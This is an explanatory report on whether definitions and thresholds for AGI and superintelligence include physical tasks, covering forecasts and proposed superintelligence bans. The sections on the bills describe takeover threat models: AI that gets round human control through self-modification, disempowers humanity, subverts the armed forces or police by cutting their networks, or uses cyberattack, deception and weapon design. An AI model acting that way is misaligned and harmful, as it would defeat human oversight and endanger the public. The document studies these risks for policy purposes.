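# Leaving Physical Tasks Out of the Thresholds for Superhuman AI

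## What does it mean to leave physical tasks out of a threshold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, rather than just in one speciality such as chess. Definitions differ on which tasks count. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the common definition of a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in thinking, judging, learning or communicating. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people across nearly all the tasks that count. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call to prohibit its development, describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks".

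Neither description includes manual tasks. A system that could prove theorems, keep a company's accounts and write its software could qualify even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. This omission mattered little while AGI was only a research goal, but it matters more now that legislators have begun to attach consequences to such definitions.

A generality threshold is a line that an AI crosses when it matches or beats people in a stated share of a stated set of tasks. A halt trigger is a condition that, once it holds, obliges developers or states to stop training or deploying a system. A forecaster can use a generality threshold to date a milestone without obliging anyone to stop anything, but a lawmaker can also turn one into a halt trigger. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a US bill of this kind on 23 September 2026, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)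 reported. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to ban any system that equals or outdoes people in "cognitive performance and capabilities" over a wide spread of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. (The bill's word is superintelligence, though most researchers would attach that bar, matching people, to AGI.)

That clause is a performance definition, which is based on how well a system does tasks compared with people. The bill also has an outcome definition, which is based on what a system could bring about by any means. This second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Leaving out physical tasks changes which systems meet a performance definition, but under an outcome definition, the lack of a body matters only if it would prevent the outcome.

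Some triggers for extra safety measures depend on specific dangerous capabilities rather than on generality. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use triggers of this kind, and that such capabilities may arrive before AGI on any definition of it.

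### The bar and the list

Every generality threshold combines a bar for how good a system must be at each task with a list of the tasks that count. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) calls the depth of a system's ability "performance" and its breadth "generality". On its scale, a "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence outperforms every human on a wide range of them. The comparison group for each task is people who already have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

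Morris and colleagues did not write the list of tasks. They also declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high and probably below 100%.

A threshold can be higher than its wording suggests. The phrase "anything a human can do on a computer" sounds like ordinary human ability, but the forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that people vary so much that a system meeting it would have to equal the best person at every task. It is just as hard to settle which tasks to include. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase "human-level" has no canonical distribution of tasks behind it, and that there is no agreed way of adding abilities together.

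The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition excludes both primarily physical occupations and the physical tasks within other occupations. Plumbing is presumably excluded entirely, including the diagnosis and planning a plumber does, while architecture is included except for tasks such as the physical part of site visits.

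Leaving physical tasks out of a definition does not necessarily lead to earlier forecasts. The Institute's forecasters were asked to assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that a system meeting its non-physical definition exists. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. In 2026, the median forecast for the first "general" AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was November 2030, even though that question includes robotics. However, different people answered the two questions, and the Institute sets a very high bar, the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation.

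Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general" AI, with a median of September 2027. The three-year gap between this date and the one for the stricter question doesn't isolate the effect of requiring robotics, because the questions also differ in other criteria. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the stricter definition is too demanding because it requires general robotic abilities, which lag, and too lax because a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Measuring the effect of the task list alone requires comparing thresholds that demand the same level of performance.

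### Cognitive, remote and computer-based

Writers who leave physical tasks out call the remaining tasks "cognitive", "remote" or "computer-based". These terms cover different sets of tasks, but writers often use them interchangeably.

"Cognitive" sorts tasks by what makes them hard. Bricklaying falls outside because the difficulty lies largely in handling things. Arguing a case before a jury falls inside, wherever the court sits. (Morris and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any non-physical task.)

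Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and a network connection. An advocate who must appear in court in person does cognitive work that is not remote.

"Computer-based" tasks are those done through a channel such as a screen, a keyboard or a microphone. Some of them can't be done remotely. For example, an analyst who reads secret files on a terminal with no outside connection can't do that work from home. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines the computer-based and remote criteria in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes "powerful AI" as having all the interfaces available to a person working virtually, and as able to take any action or remote operation that those interfaces allow.

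That last clause still includes some physical work. A crane operator who shifts containers over a video link works remotely and at a computer, but the hard part of the job is moving heavy objects accurately.

| Task | Cognitive? | Remote? | Computer-based? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguing a case in a courtroom | Yes | No | No |
| Reading secret files on an isolated terminal | Yes | No | Yes |
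| Operating a crane over a video link | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laying bricks | No | No | No |

Careful writers switch between these columns. Sarma and colleagues describe one definition on which AI matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, then gloss it as the ability to automate almost all *remote* cognitive work. The gloss excludes the courtroom advocate, whom the definition includes. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

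A definition of "fully general" AI can leave out physical tasks. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale of generality whose top level, the "fully general AI system", requires the entire range of human cognitive tasks but no physical ones. Roboticists sometimes include physical tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), for example, uses the term "physical AGI" for AI that must combine broad understanding with reliable action in the physical world.

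### The arithmetic

Let D be the set of task domains on the list, and let a system's score be the fraction of the domains in D where it meets the human standard. Every domain counts equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

In a hypothetical case, D has 100 domains, 70 cognitive and 30 physical, and a system meets the bar in 68 of the cognitive domains and 2 of the physical ones.

| Domains counted | Bar met in | Score | Threshold of "most" | Threshold of 95% |
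|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive only | 68 of 70 | 97% | Passes | Passes |
| All | 70 of 100 | 70% | Passes | Fails |

Both rows describe the same system. If the threshold is "most", meaning more than half, the choice of list makes no difference. If it is 95%, or any other share above 70% and up to 97%, the choice of list determines whether the system meets it.

The system is also not close to passing on the full list. It needs 25 more domains to reach 95, and only 2 cognitive domains remain. At least 23 must therefore be physical, so the system would have to go from 2 physical domains to at least 25 out of 30.

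The general rule follows from writing the score as a weighted sum. Let p be the share of D that is physical, c the share of cognitive domains in which the system meets the bar, and f the share of physical domains in which it does. Then:

score = (1 − p) × c + p × f

A system with no physical skill has f = 0. Since c cannot exceed 1, its score cannot exceed 1 − p. If p is 30%, for example, the score can be at most 70%. The system cannot reach a required share above that limit without robotics, however good it becomes at everything else.

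When a threshold is high, including even a few physical domains can exclude a system with no physical skill. If the required share is 95%, for example, a system that is perfect at every non-physical domain still fails when 6% of the domains on the list are physical. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, and the higher it is, the more the make-up of the list matters. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". A system with no physical skill could meet a condition of that form as long as physical work made up less than half of the total.

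### How large is the physical share?

The 30% in the example is made up, but psychologists' lists of human abilities give a rough idea of real values. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human mental abilities built on a century of test results. It tests an AI in ten domains, which include reasoning, mathematics, memory and vision but not motor skills or touch. Each domain has a weight of 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

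*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad domains in one version of the underlying theory, and reports that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six of them as physical or sensory. That makes p, the physical share, 37.5%, so a system without those abilities could score at most 62.5%. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57% on the other ten domains. If all sixteen had equal weight and it scored zero on the excluded six, its overall score would be about 36%. The true physical share is probably somewhat lower than 37.5%, because the paper elsewhere describes the six as "sensory, motor, and domain-specific", and specialised knowledge need not involve a body.

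*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by another team, divides the same theory differently. It keeps five domains, one of which combines sensory and motor abilities. If the domains count equally, p is 20% and the ceiling is 80%. But the paper also sorts its domains into two large groups, cognitive and sensory/motor, and if each group carried half the weight, the ceiling would fall to 50%. Visual processing appears in both groups, which suggests that the line between them could be drawn in different places. Because p depends on how finely someone divides each kind of ability, a 95% threshold with no published list behind it is not yet a definite condition.

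Counting every domain equally is also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that even when a definition takes its domains from an established theory, its proponents still decide how to weight them and combine the scores. One could instead weight domains by hours worked or by wages, and either would change p.

A threshold could also use a different kind of average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares totals under a range of averaging rules, some of which penalize uneven ability. Under a geometric mean, for instance, the scores are multiplied, so a single zero makes the total zero. The invented system scores 97% on cognitive domains and about 7% on physical ones. With weights of 70 and 30, its ordinary average is 70% and its geometric mean is about 43%. A system with no physical skill would score zero under the geometric mean, but could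 score up to 1 − p under the ordinary average.

A system may outperform people at cognitive tasks but not physical ones. In a research definition, whether to call it superhuman is a dispute over a word, but in a halt trigger the answer determines whether training stops. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a disembodied system, one that acts only through digital channels and has no physical skill of its own, should trigger a halt once it outperforms people at cognitive work. Much of that decision depends on whether weak manipulation (grasping, moving and assembling objects) limits the danger. If it does, a threshold that waits for robotics gives up little safety and avoids halting useful systems. If a system can do grave harm through computers, connected machines and other people, the same threshold could come too late.

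## Which definitions of general intelligence leave physical tasks out, and why?

The founders of AI research expected machines to do physical work too. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car and have a fight, as well as read Shakespeare and play office politics. Mitchell (2024) quotes both predictions in a *Science* essay on what AGI means.

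The term came later. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence". Morris and colleagues credit him with the first use, though Mitchell dates the coinage to the early 2000s. Gubrud's systems would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. These are physical settings, but Gubrud wanted to replace the human brains in them, and he didn't say whether the same system must also do physical work such as digging.

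Nils Nilsson, another of AI's founders, came closer to requiring manual work. In 2005 he wrote that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay" (quoted in Brynjolfsson 2022). His "employment test" measures progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, suggested running the test by fixing a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. For a US commercial driver's licence, a machine would have to pass both the written exam and the driving exam. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* also assumes that manual work counts, since it treats making coffee in a randomly chosen home as a special case of Nilsson's test. But Nilsson asked only for "most" tasks, so a machine that could not do manual work might still pass.

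The cognitive wording comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel. According to Morris and colleagues, they popularised the term AGI among computer scientists from 2001 and described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs and machines alike, and they point out that machines can have sensors and actuators (the parts that move things) totally unlike ours. This gave Legg a reason to be wary of tests that depend on a body. He still defines AGI in cognitive terms. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds that an agent able to handle the cognitive tasks most people perform will exist by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six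 years after that.

Goertzel was less consistent. In 2012 he and his colleagues proposed the "coffee test", in which a robot enters an average American house and has to find the coffee machine, learn what its buttons do and make coffee. The same year he proposed a test in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as humans do and earns a degree.

Mitchell attributes the change to failures in robotics. She writes that researchers found it far easier to build a system that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry, and that the definition of AGI was "adjusted accordingly". In Scientific American, she connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easier for machines than tasks people find easy.

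Definitions of general intelligence that include physical tasks and definitions limited to cognitive ones existed side by side for about twenty years. Hans Moravec described the paradox in 1988, well before the term AGI became popular, and people kept proposing physical tests long after the cognitive wording appeared. Nilsson did so in 2005, Goertzel in 2012 and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2022, when he included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests of AGI. The cognitive kind has since become the usual one, partly through two papers that explain in some detail why they leave physical tasks out.

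### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. The third is that a definition should focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks, which they treat as essential, include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general, but a system can be AGI without it.

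They leave physical tasks out because most existing definitions already focus on non-physical tasks and because physical capabilities seem to lag behind the rest. They also consider that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge. If so, they say, a body would be part of some routes to AGI, and the definition could stay as it is.

The framework grades AI systems on five levels.

| Level | Standard on most of the tasks |
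|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at "Emerging", though they leave it to future benchmarks to place systems precisely.

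In the text of the paper, physical skill adds to a system's generality, but the table of levels doesn't quite match this principle. Its breadth scale has only two settings, "narrow" and "general", and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system already rated general would keep the same rating if it also learned to cook and lay bricks.

### A Definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They leave physical tasks out for a different reason, which is that they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". On this view, a clumsy gripper doesn't make the system controlling it any less intelligent.

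They adapted tests that psychologists use on people. The last column gives GPT-5's points out of 10 in each domain.

| Domain | Examples of what it tests | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, reading other minds | 7 |
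| Working memory | Recalling and updating short lists | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering stories, learning a user's preferences | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting anomalies, spatial reasoning | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, rhythm | 6 |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 in total, less than half as much. Each domain has its own score, so specific weaknesses are visible, such as GPT-5's zero for storing new memories. A system with no body can still fall well short on this scale.

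The distinction between a mind and its equipment is hard to apply consistently, though. The auditory tests cover how natural a system's synthesised voice sounds, and the speed tests cover how fast and accurately it moves a pointer such as a virtual mouse. These abilities seem to depend on output machinery about as much as a motor skill does. They differ from the excluded abilities because a system can show them through a computer.

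Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score measures human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", and doesn't directly predict automation. Marcus is one of the co-authors, so he has now supported a definition that doesn't test whether an AI can work in a kitchen.

### OpenAI's "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", but doesn't say whether that work includes manual work. Mitchell takes "most" to leave out tasks that need physical intelligence. Morris and colleagues think the phrase might imply robotics, but they infer that OpenAI didn't intend this because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a company can close a division because progress is slow or money is short without changing its definition of AGI.

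The ambiguity greatly affects how high the bar is. Suppose, for illustration, that physical work makes up 40% of all economically valuable work and that a system has no physical skill.

- If manual work counts, the system must outperform people at more than 50 of every 100 units of work. All of them must come from the 60 non-physical units, so it needs more than 83% of those.
- If manual work doesn't count and "most" applies to what remains, the system needs just over 30 of the 60.
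- If "most" simply means the non-physical part, as Mitchell's reading suggests, the system needs all 60 or close to it.

A company could therefore announce AGI, or deny having built it, with much the same system.

Critics also object to defining general intelligence by economic value. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that such definitions reduce complex scientific and social questions to economic metrics. Morris and colleagues say that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. The same could be true of unpaid physical work, such as caring for an elderly parent at home.

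### Definitions that keep physical tasks

Surveys of AI researchers have included physical tasks. In October 2023, Korzekwa and co-authors at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked when unaided machines would outperform humans in "every possible task", and another asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. Neither question is limited to cognitive work, so both cover jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Metaculus's stricter question on general AI also includes robotics.

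Other researchers have given the physical version its own name. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, define "embodied AGI" as embodied AI that interacts as people do and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world with human-level proficiency. They set out five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

1. The robot reliably does a single task, such as grasping objects, even in unfamiliar surroundings.
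2. It breaks an instruction into steps, for example grasping and then cutting, but only within a fixed set of skills.
3. It handles very different kinds of task and adapts as conditions change, but remains unreliable on anything entirely new.
4. It copes with a broad range of tasks it has never seen.
5. It meets a wide spectrum of people's daily needs and understands their emotions and relationships.

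In May 2025 Wang and Sun placed robots between their first and second levels. One system they cite could grasp objects under varied lighting and against varied backgrounds but could do nothing else. Their top level requires considerable cognitive ability, including self-awareness and social understanding, as well as physical skill, so embodied AGI is harder to reach than cognitive AGI.

*Physical AI*, a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback. The applications it covers include infrastructure and scientific experiments as well as robotics. Its ultimate goal is "physical AGI". The word "physical" would be unnecessary if people still took "AGI" alone to include physical work.

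### What scope does to the forecasts

Cognitive tasks are a subset of all tasks, so a machine can't outperform people at every task before it outperforms them at every cognitive task. A consistent forecaster therefore shouldn't give an earlier date for all tasks than for cognitive tasks alone, though dates from different surveys don't always follow this order.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030, from an earlier round of its public survey, for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The table lists that date alongside those from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute.

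| Who answered | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project survey | Beat people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | Beat people at every possible task | 2047 |
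| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | Make all occupations fully automatable | 2116 |

As expected, the forecast for all tasks (2047) is later than the one for cognitive tasks (2030), and the forecast for all occupations is more than sixty years later than the one for non-physical occupations. But the Institute's experts expect AI to master non-physical work three years later than the AI Impacts researchers expect it to master all tasks.

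That discrepancy grows when the two figures are calculated on the same basis. The Institute's 2050 date assumes that the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which would be reached between 2050 and 2065 based on the experts' answers. A straight line between those two dates gives about 2057, ten years after the date for every possible task. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

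Adding physical tasks such as plumbing cannot make the list easier to complete, so other differences between the surveys must account for the reversal. The Institute asked in what year most of its panel would agree that a commercial product exists, and set a limit on the product's running costs. AI Impacts asked about what machines could do if science continued undisrupted. The surveys also had different panels, who answered more than two years apart.

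The AI Impacts dates are also old and may have changed a lot since. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for machines taking over every occupation moved 48 years earlier. In the 2023 survey, the two medians are still 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably take over every occupation. Both questions include physical work, so leaving it out doesn't explain the gap.

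AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the distribution instead of a median. In its analysis, experts see a 20% chance that full automation of tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A difference of a few years between two surveys is small compared with that 55-year range. No pair of dates in the table isolates the effect of scope, because nobody asked one panel about both lists at the same time and with the same threshold.

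### Was the definition narrowed to fit the machines?

Convenience is one possible reason for leaving physical tasks out. An evaluator can put a written question to a model thousands of times in an afternoon, while the coffee test needs a robot and a supply of unfamiliar kitchens. But Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, observe that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into measurable criteria than non-physical ones, and they call the choice by Morris and colleagues "unexplained". That is slightly unfair, since Morris and colleagues mention the lag in robotics. The lag explains why a definition that required physical skill would take longer to meet, but it doesn't show that physical skill is irrelevant to generality.

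Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument for leaving physical tasks out, at least for anyone studying intelligence. If a robot drops a cup, either its planning or its hand may have failed, and a score that combines the two is hard to interpret. Mitchell notes that many who study biological intelligence doubt that cognition can be cleanly separated from the body. In any case, the argument is about how to measure a mind, and someone who wants to predict how AI will affect jobs or what dangers it will bring needs to know what the whole system can do, including its physical equipment.

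A cognitive threshold can also give earlier warning. As long as robotics lags, a system will reach a given percentage on the list of cognitive tasks before it reaches the same percentage on the full list. *Levels of AGI* doesn't mention this advantage in its third principle, though it may matter more to a legislator than anything the principle includes.

Some people suspect, however, that researchers and companies dropped whatever their machines couldn't do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) accuse AI developers of favouring definitions of intelligence that are convenient for benchmarking or for selling products. Requiring fewer tasks does make it easier to declare success. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by four researchers who conclude that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. That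 conclusion would be much harder to defend if the standards included physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The suspicion that definitions leave out physical tasks to suit what machines can do is only partly right. When Legg and Goertzel began to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, machines were nowhere near matching people at cognitive tasks either, so the focus on cognition can't have been chosen for that reason. Researchers have also raised the cognitive standard over time. MIRI recounts that in 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "the core of human intellectual endeavor", but people stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence once machines had mastered it. The suspicion is more plausible after about 2020, when language models were improving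 quickly and Morris and colleagues cited the weakness of robots in support of leaving physical tasks out.

Even a self-serving definition could set the right threshold for a law if an AI system can do most of its damage without a body.

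## What do proposed bans on superintelligence say about physical tasks?

None of the best-known proposals to ban or restrict superintelligence requires a system to have any physical skill to count as superintelligent. Some consider only cognitive performance, so it doesn't matter whether the system has hands. Others define superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than by the tasks it can perform. These proposals mostly leave open whether people may do the physical part for the system.

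Five texts represent the range of proposals. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Congress. It would set up a testing programme rather than a ban, but much of its definition of superintelligence reappears in the bill from Sanders and Casar. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025, and MIRI published a draft international agreement in November. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

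| Text | Kind of definition | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Performance | "essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| U.S. Congress, S. 2938 | Both, and a system must meet every condition | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" |
| Sanders and Casar | Both, and either is enough | "human cognitive performance"; "disempowerment of humanity" |
| ControlAI's UK bill | Outcome | "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" |
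| MIRI's draft agreement | Outcome, backed by limits on training | "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" |

### Where the word "cognitive" goes

The signatories of the Statement want a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a separate bill on the construction of data centres, quotes this demand. Only the description accompanying the demand defines superintelligence, and it limits the tasks to "cognitive" ones. This excludes physical tasks such as bricklaying but still sets a very high bar, since a system has to beat every person at nearly every cognitive task.

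One condition in S. 2938's definition is that the AI lets "a device or software" match or exceed people's cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". Here "cognitive" describes the performance, and nothing in the clause restricts the domains, so they could include plumbing. An official applying the definition would then compare the system with a plumber at diagnosing a leak and planning the repair, but not at doing the physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, by contrast, presumably leaves plumbing out altogether.

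That reading of S. 2938 isn't certain. The clause's examples are decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour, which are mental abilities rather than trades, so a court might take "domains" to mean domains of thought. On either reading, a system with no physical skill can get a perfect score, because the ceiling of 1 − p applies only when physical tasks are on the list.

The words "a device or software" support the same reading, because they allow for software without a body as well as robots. The bill's opening section describes AI as advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", without mentioning cognition, but that passage only explains why Congress should act. The definition comes later.

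The bar in S. 2938 is also vaguer than the Statement's. "Most" suggests more than half of the domains, while the Statement uses "essentially all". S. 2938 doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best in the world.

### When one condition is enough

A system counts as superintelligence under S. 2938 only if it has three traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

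1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control, with grave risks to humanity.

The second trait is a performance condition, and the third is closer to an outcome condition, because it concerns what the system could bring about. The "open-ended environments" in the first trait presumably include the internet as well as physical places like streets and kitchens, because the bill's general definition of AI covers decisions that influence "real or virtual environments".

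Sanders and Casar joined their cognitive clause and their disempowerment clause with "or", so a system has to meet only one of them to count as superintelligence. Their summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one form of disempowerment. Under their ban, a disembodied system that met the cognitive clause would be illegal even if everyone agreed that it could never overthrow anything. S. 2938 joins its conditions with "and", so the same system would not be superintelligence under that bill unless it also had the other two traits.

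The definition in S. 2938 has little effect, though, because a developer's duties depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Anyone who trains a system with more than 10^26 operations must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those who refuse may not deploy the system and face fines of at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence is only a subject for the programme to study. The Department would help Congress judge whether systems could reach it and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. Meeting the definition doesn't trigger a halt under S. 2938, but Sanders and Casar turned a similar clause into a halt trigger.

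### "Match or exceed", or "exceed"?

Accounts of the Sanders and Casar bill differ on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence. The sponsors' summary of 3 September 2026 uses the phrase "match or exceed", while a press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Both came out before the full text of the bill, which the sponsors had not yet released when Axios published *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

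Reporters who wrote after the bill's release on 23 September all used the stronger verb. The Associated Press received the bill first, and its report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses the phrase "exceeds human cognition across domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

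The reporters were probably paraphrasing, though the sponsors might have raised the threshold between the summary and the bill. A journalist short of space could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceeds", especially when writing about superintelligence. The summary also shares whole phrases with S. 2938, including the one about systems that someone could easily modify. Where the summary has "a broad range of domains or tasks", Stan has "most domains or tasks", which is the wording of S. 2938. If the final bill follows S. 2938 that closely, it probably uses "match or exceed" too, but only the bill's text can settle the question.

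The choice of verb matters less than it seems, because the two versions differ only over domains where the system and people perform equally well. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that at least matched people in most domains would already be well ahead of them in many. The change from "a broad range" to "most" could matter more, because 40 domains out of 100 might well be a broad range but are not most of them.

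The outcome clause also seems to have changed. The summary has only "disempowerment", whereas Cappelletti and Stan both report "destruction or disempowerment". Including "destruction" adds little, since destroying humanity would also disempower it.

Accounts differ on a further category, systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, Casar drew attention to a ban on these systems, whose characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new federal department to watch for, which is much weaker than a ban. None of these characteristics involves physical skill, since even the one about weapons concerns their design.

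### A definition with no tasks in it

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft UK bill defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because its capabilities allow it to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police) as they do their work. The bill contains no comparison between AI and people.

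Any one of the five verbs is enough to meet the definition. Neutralising an army seems to require weapons, but subverting one may not. An AI that locked officers out of the networks they use to give orders might have made them ineffective without moving anything. The definition covers both armed and unarmed methods and does not distinguish between them.

This threshold also depends on the damage a system could do, not on how general it is. A system that was good at only one thing would qualify if it could use that to paralyse the police and endanger the country, while a system that beat everyone at every cognitive task would not qualify if it couldn't do that kind of damage. In practice, somebody would have to show that a system could do this damage before it had done any, and section 3 doesn't provide a test for that.

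Section 5 is more specific. It deals with "precursor skills", meaning capabilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four of them in regulations, and could add more:

- **Cyberattack.** The system can break into information systems, networks or digital infrastructure.
- **Persuasion and deception.** It can get people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that go against public safety, public health or national security.
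- **Raising money.** It can obtain or control enough assets, credit or revenue to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources".
- **High-risk technology.** It can "design, produce, modify or procure" technologies that present a substantial risk to public safety or national security.

A disembodied system could have any of the first three. The fourth deals with physical things, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and other weapons, vehicles, robots or unmanned systems that can cause physical harm. But its verbs are again joined by "or", so any one of them is enough. Producing a weapon is physical work, while designing one is cognitive and ordering one involves correspondence and payment. The draft mentions robots as things an AI might build or buy, and doesn't require the AI to have a robot body itself.

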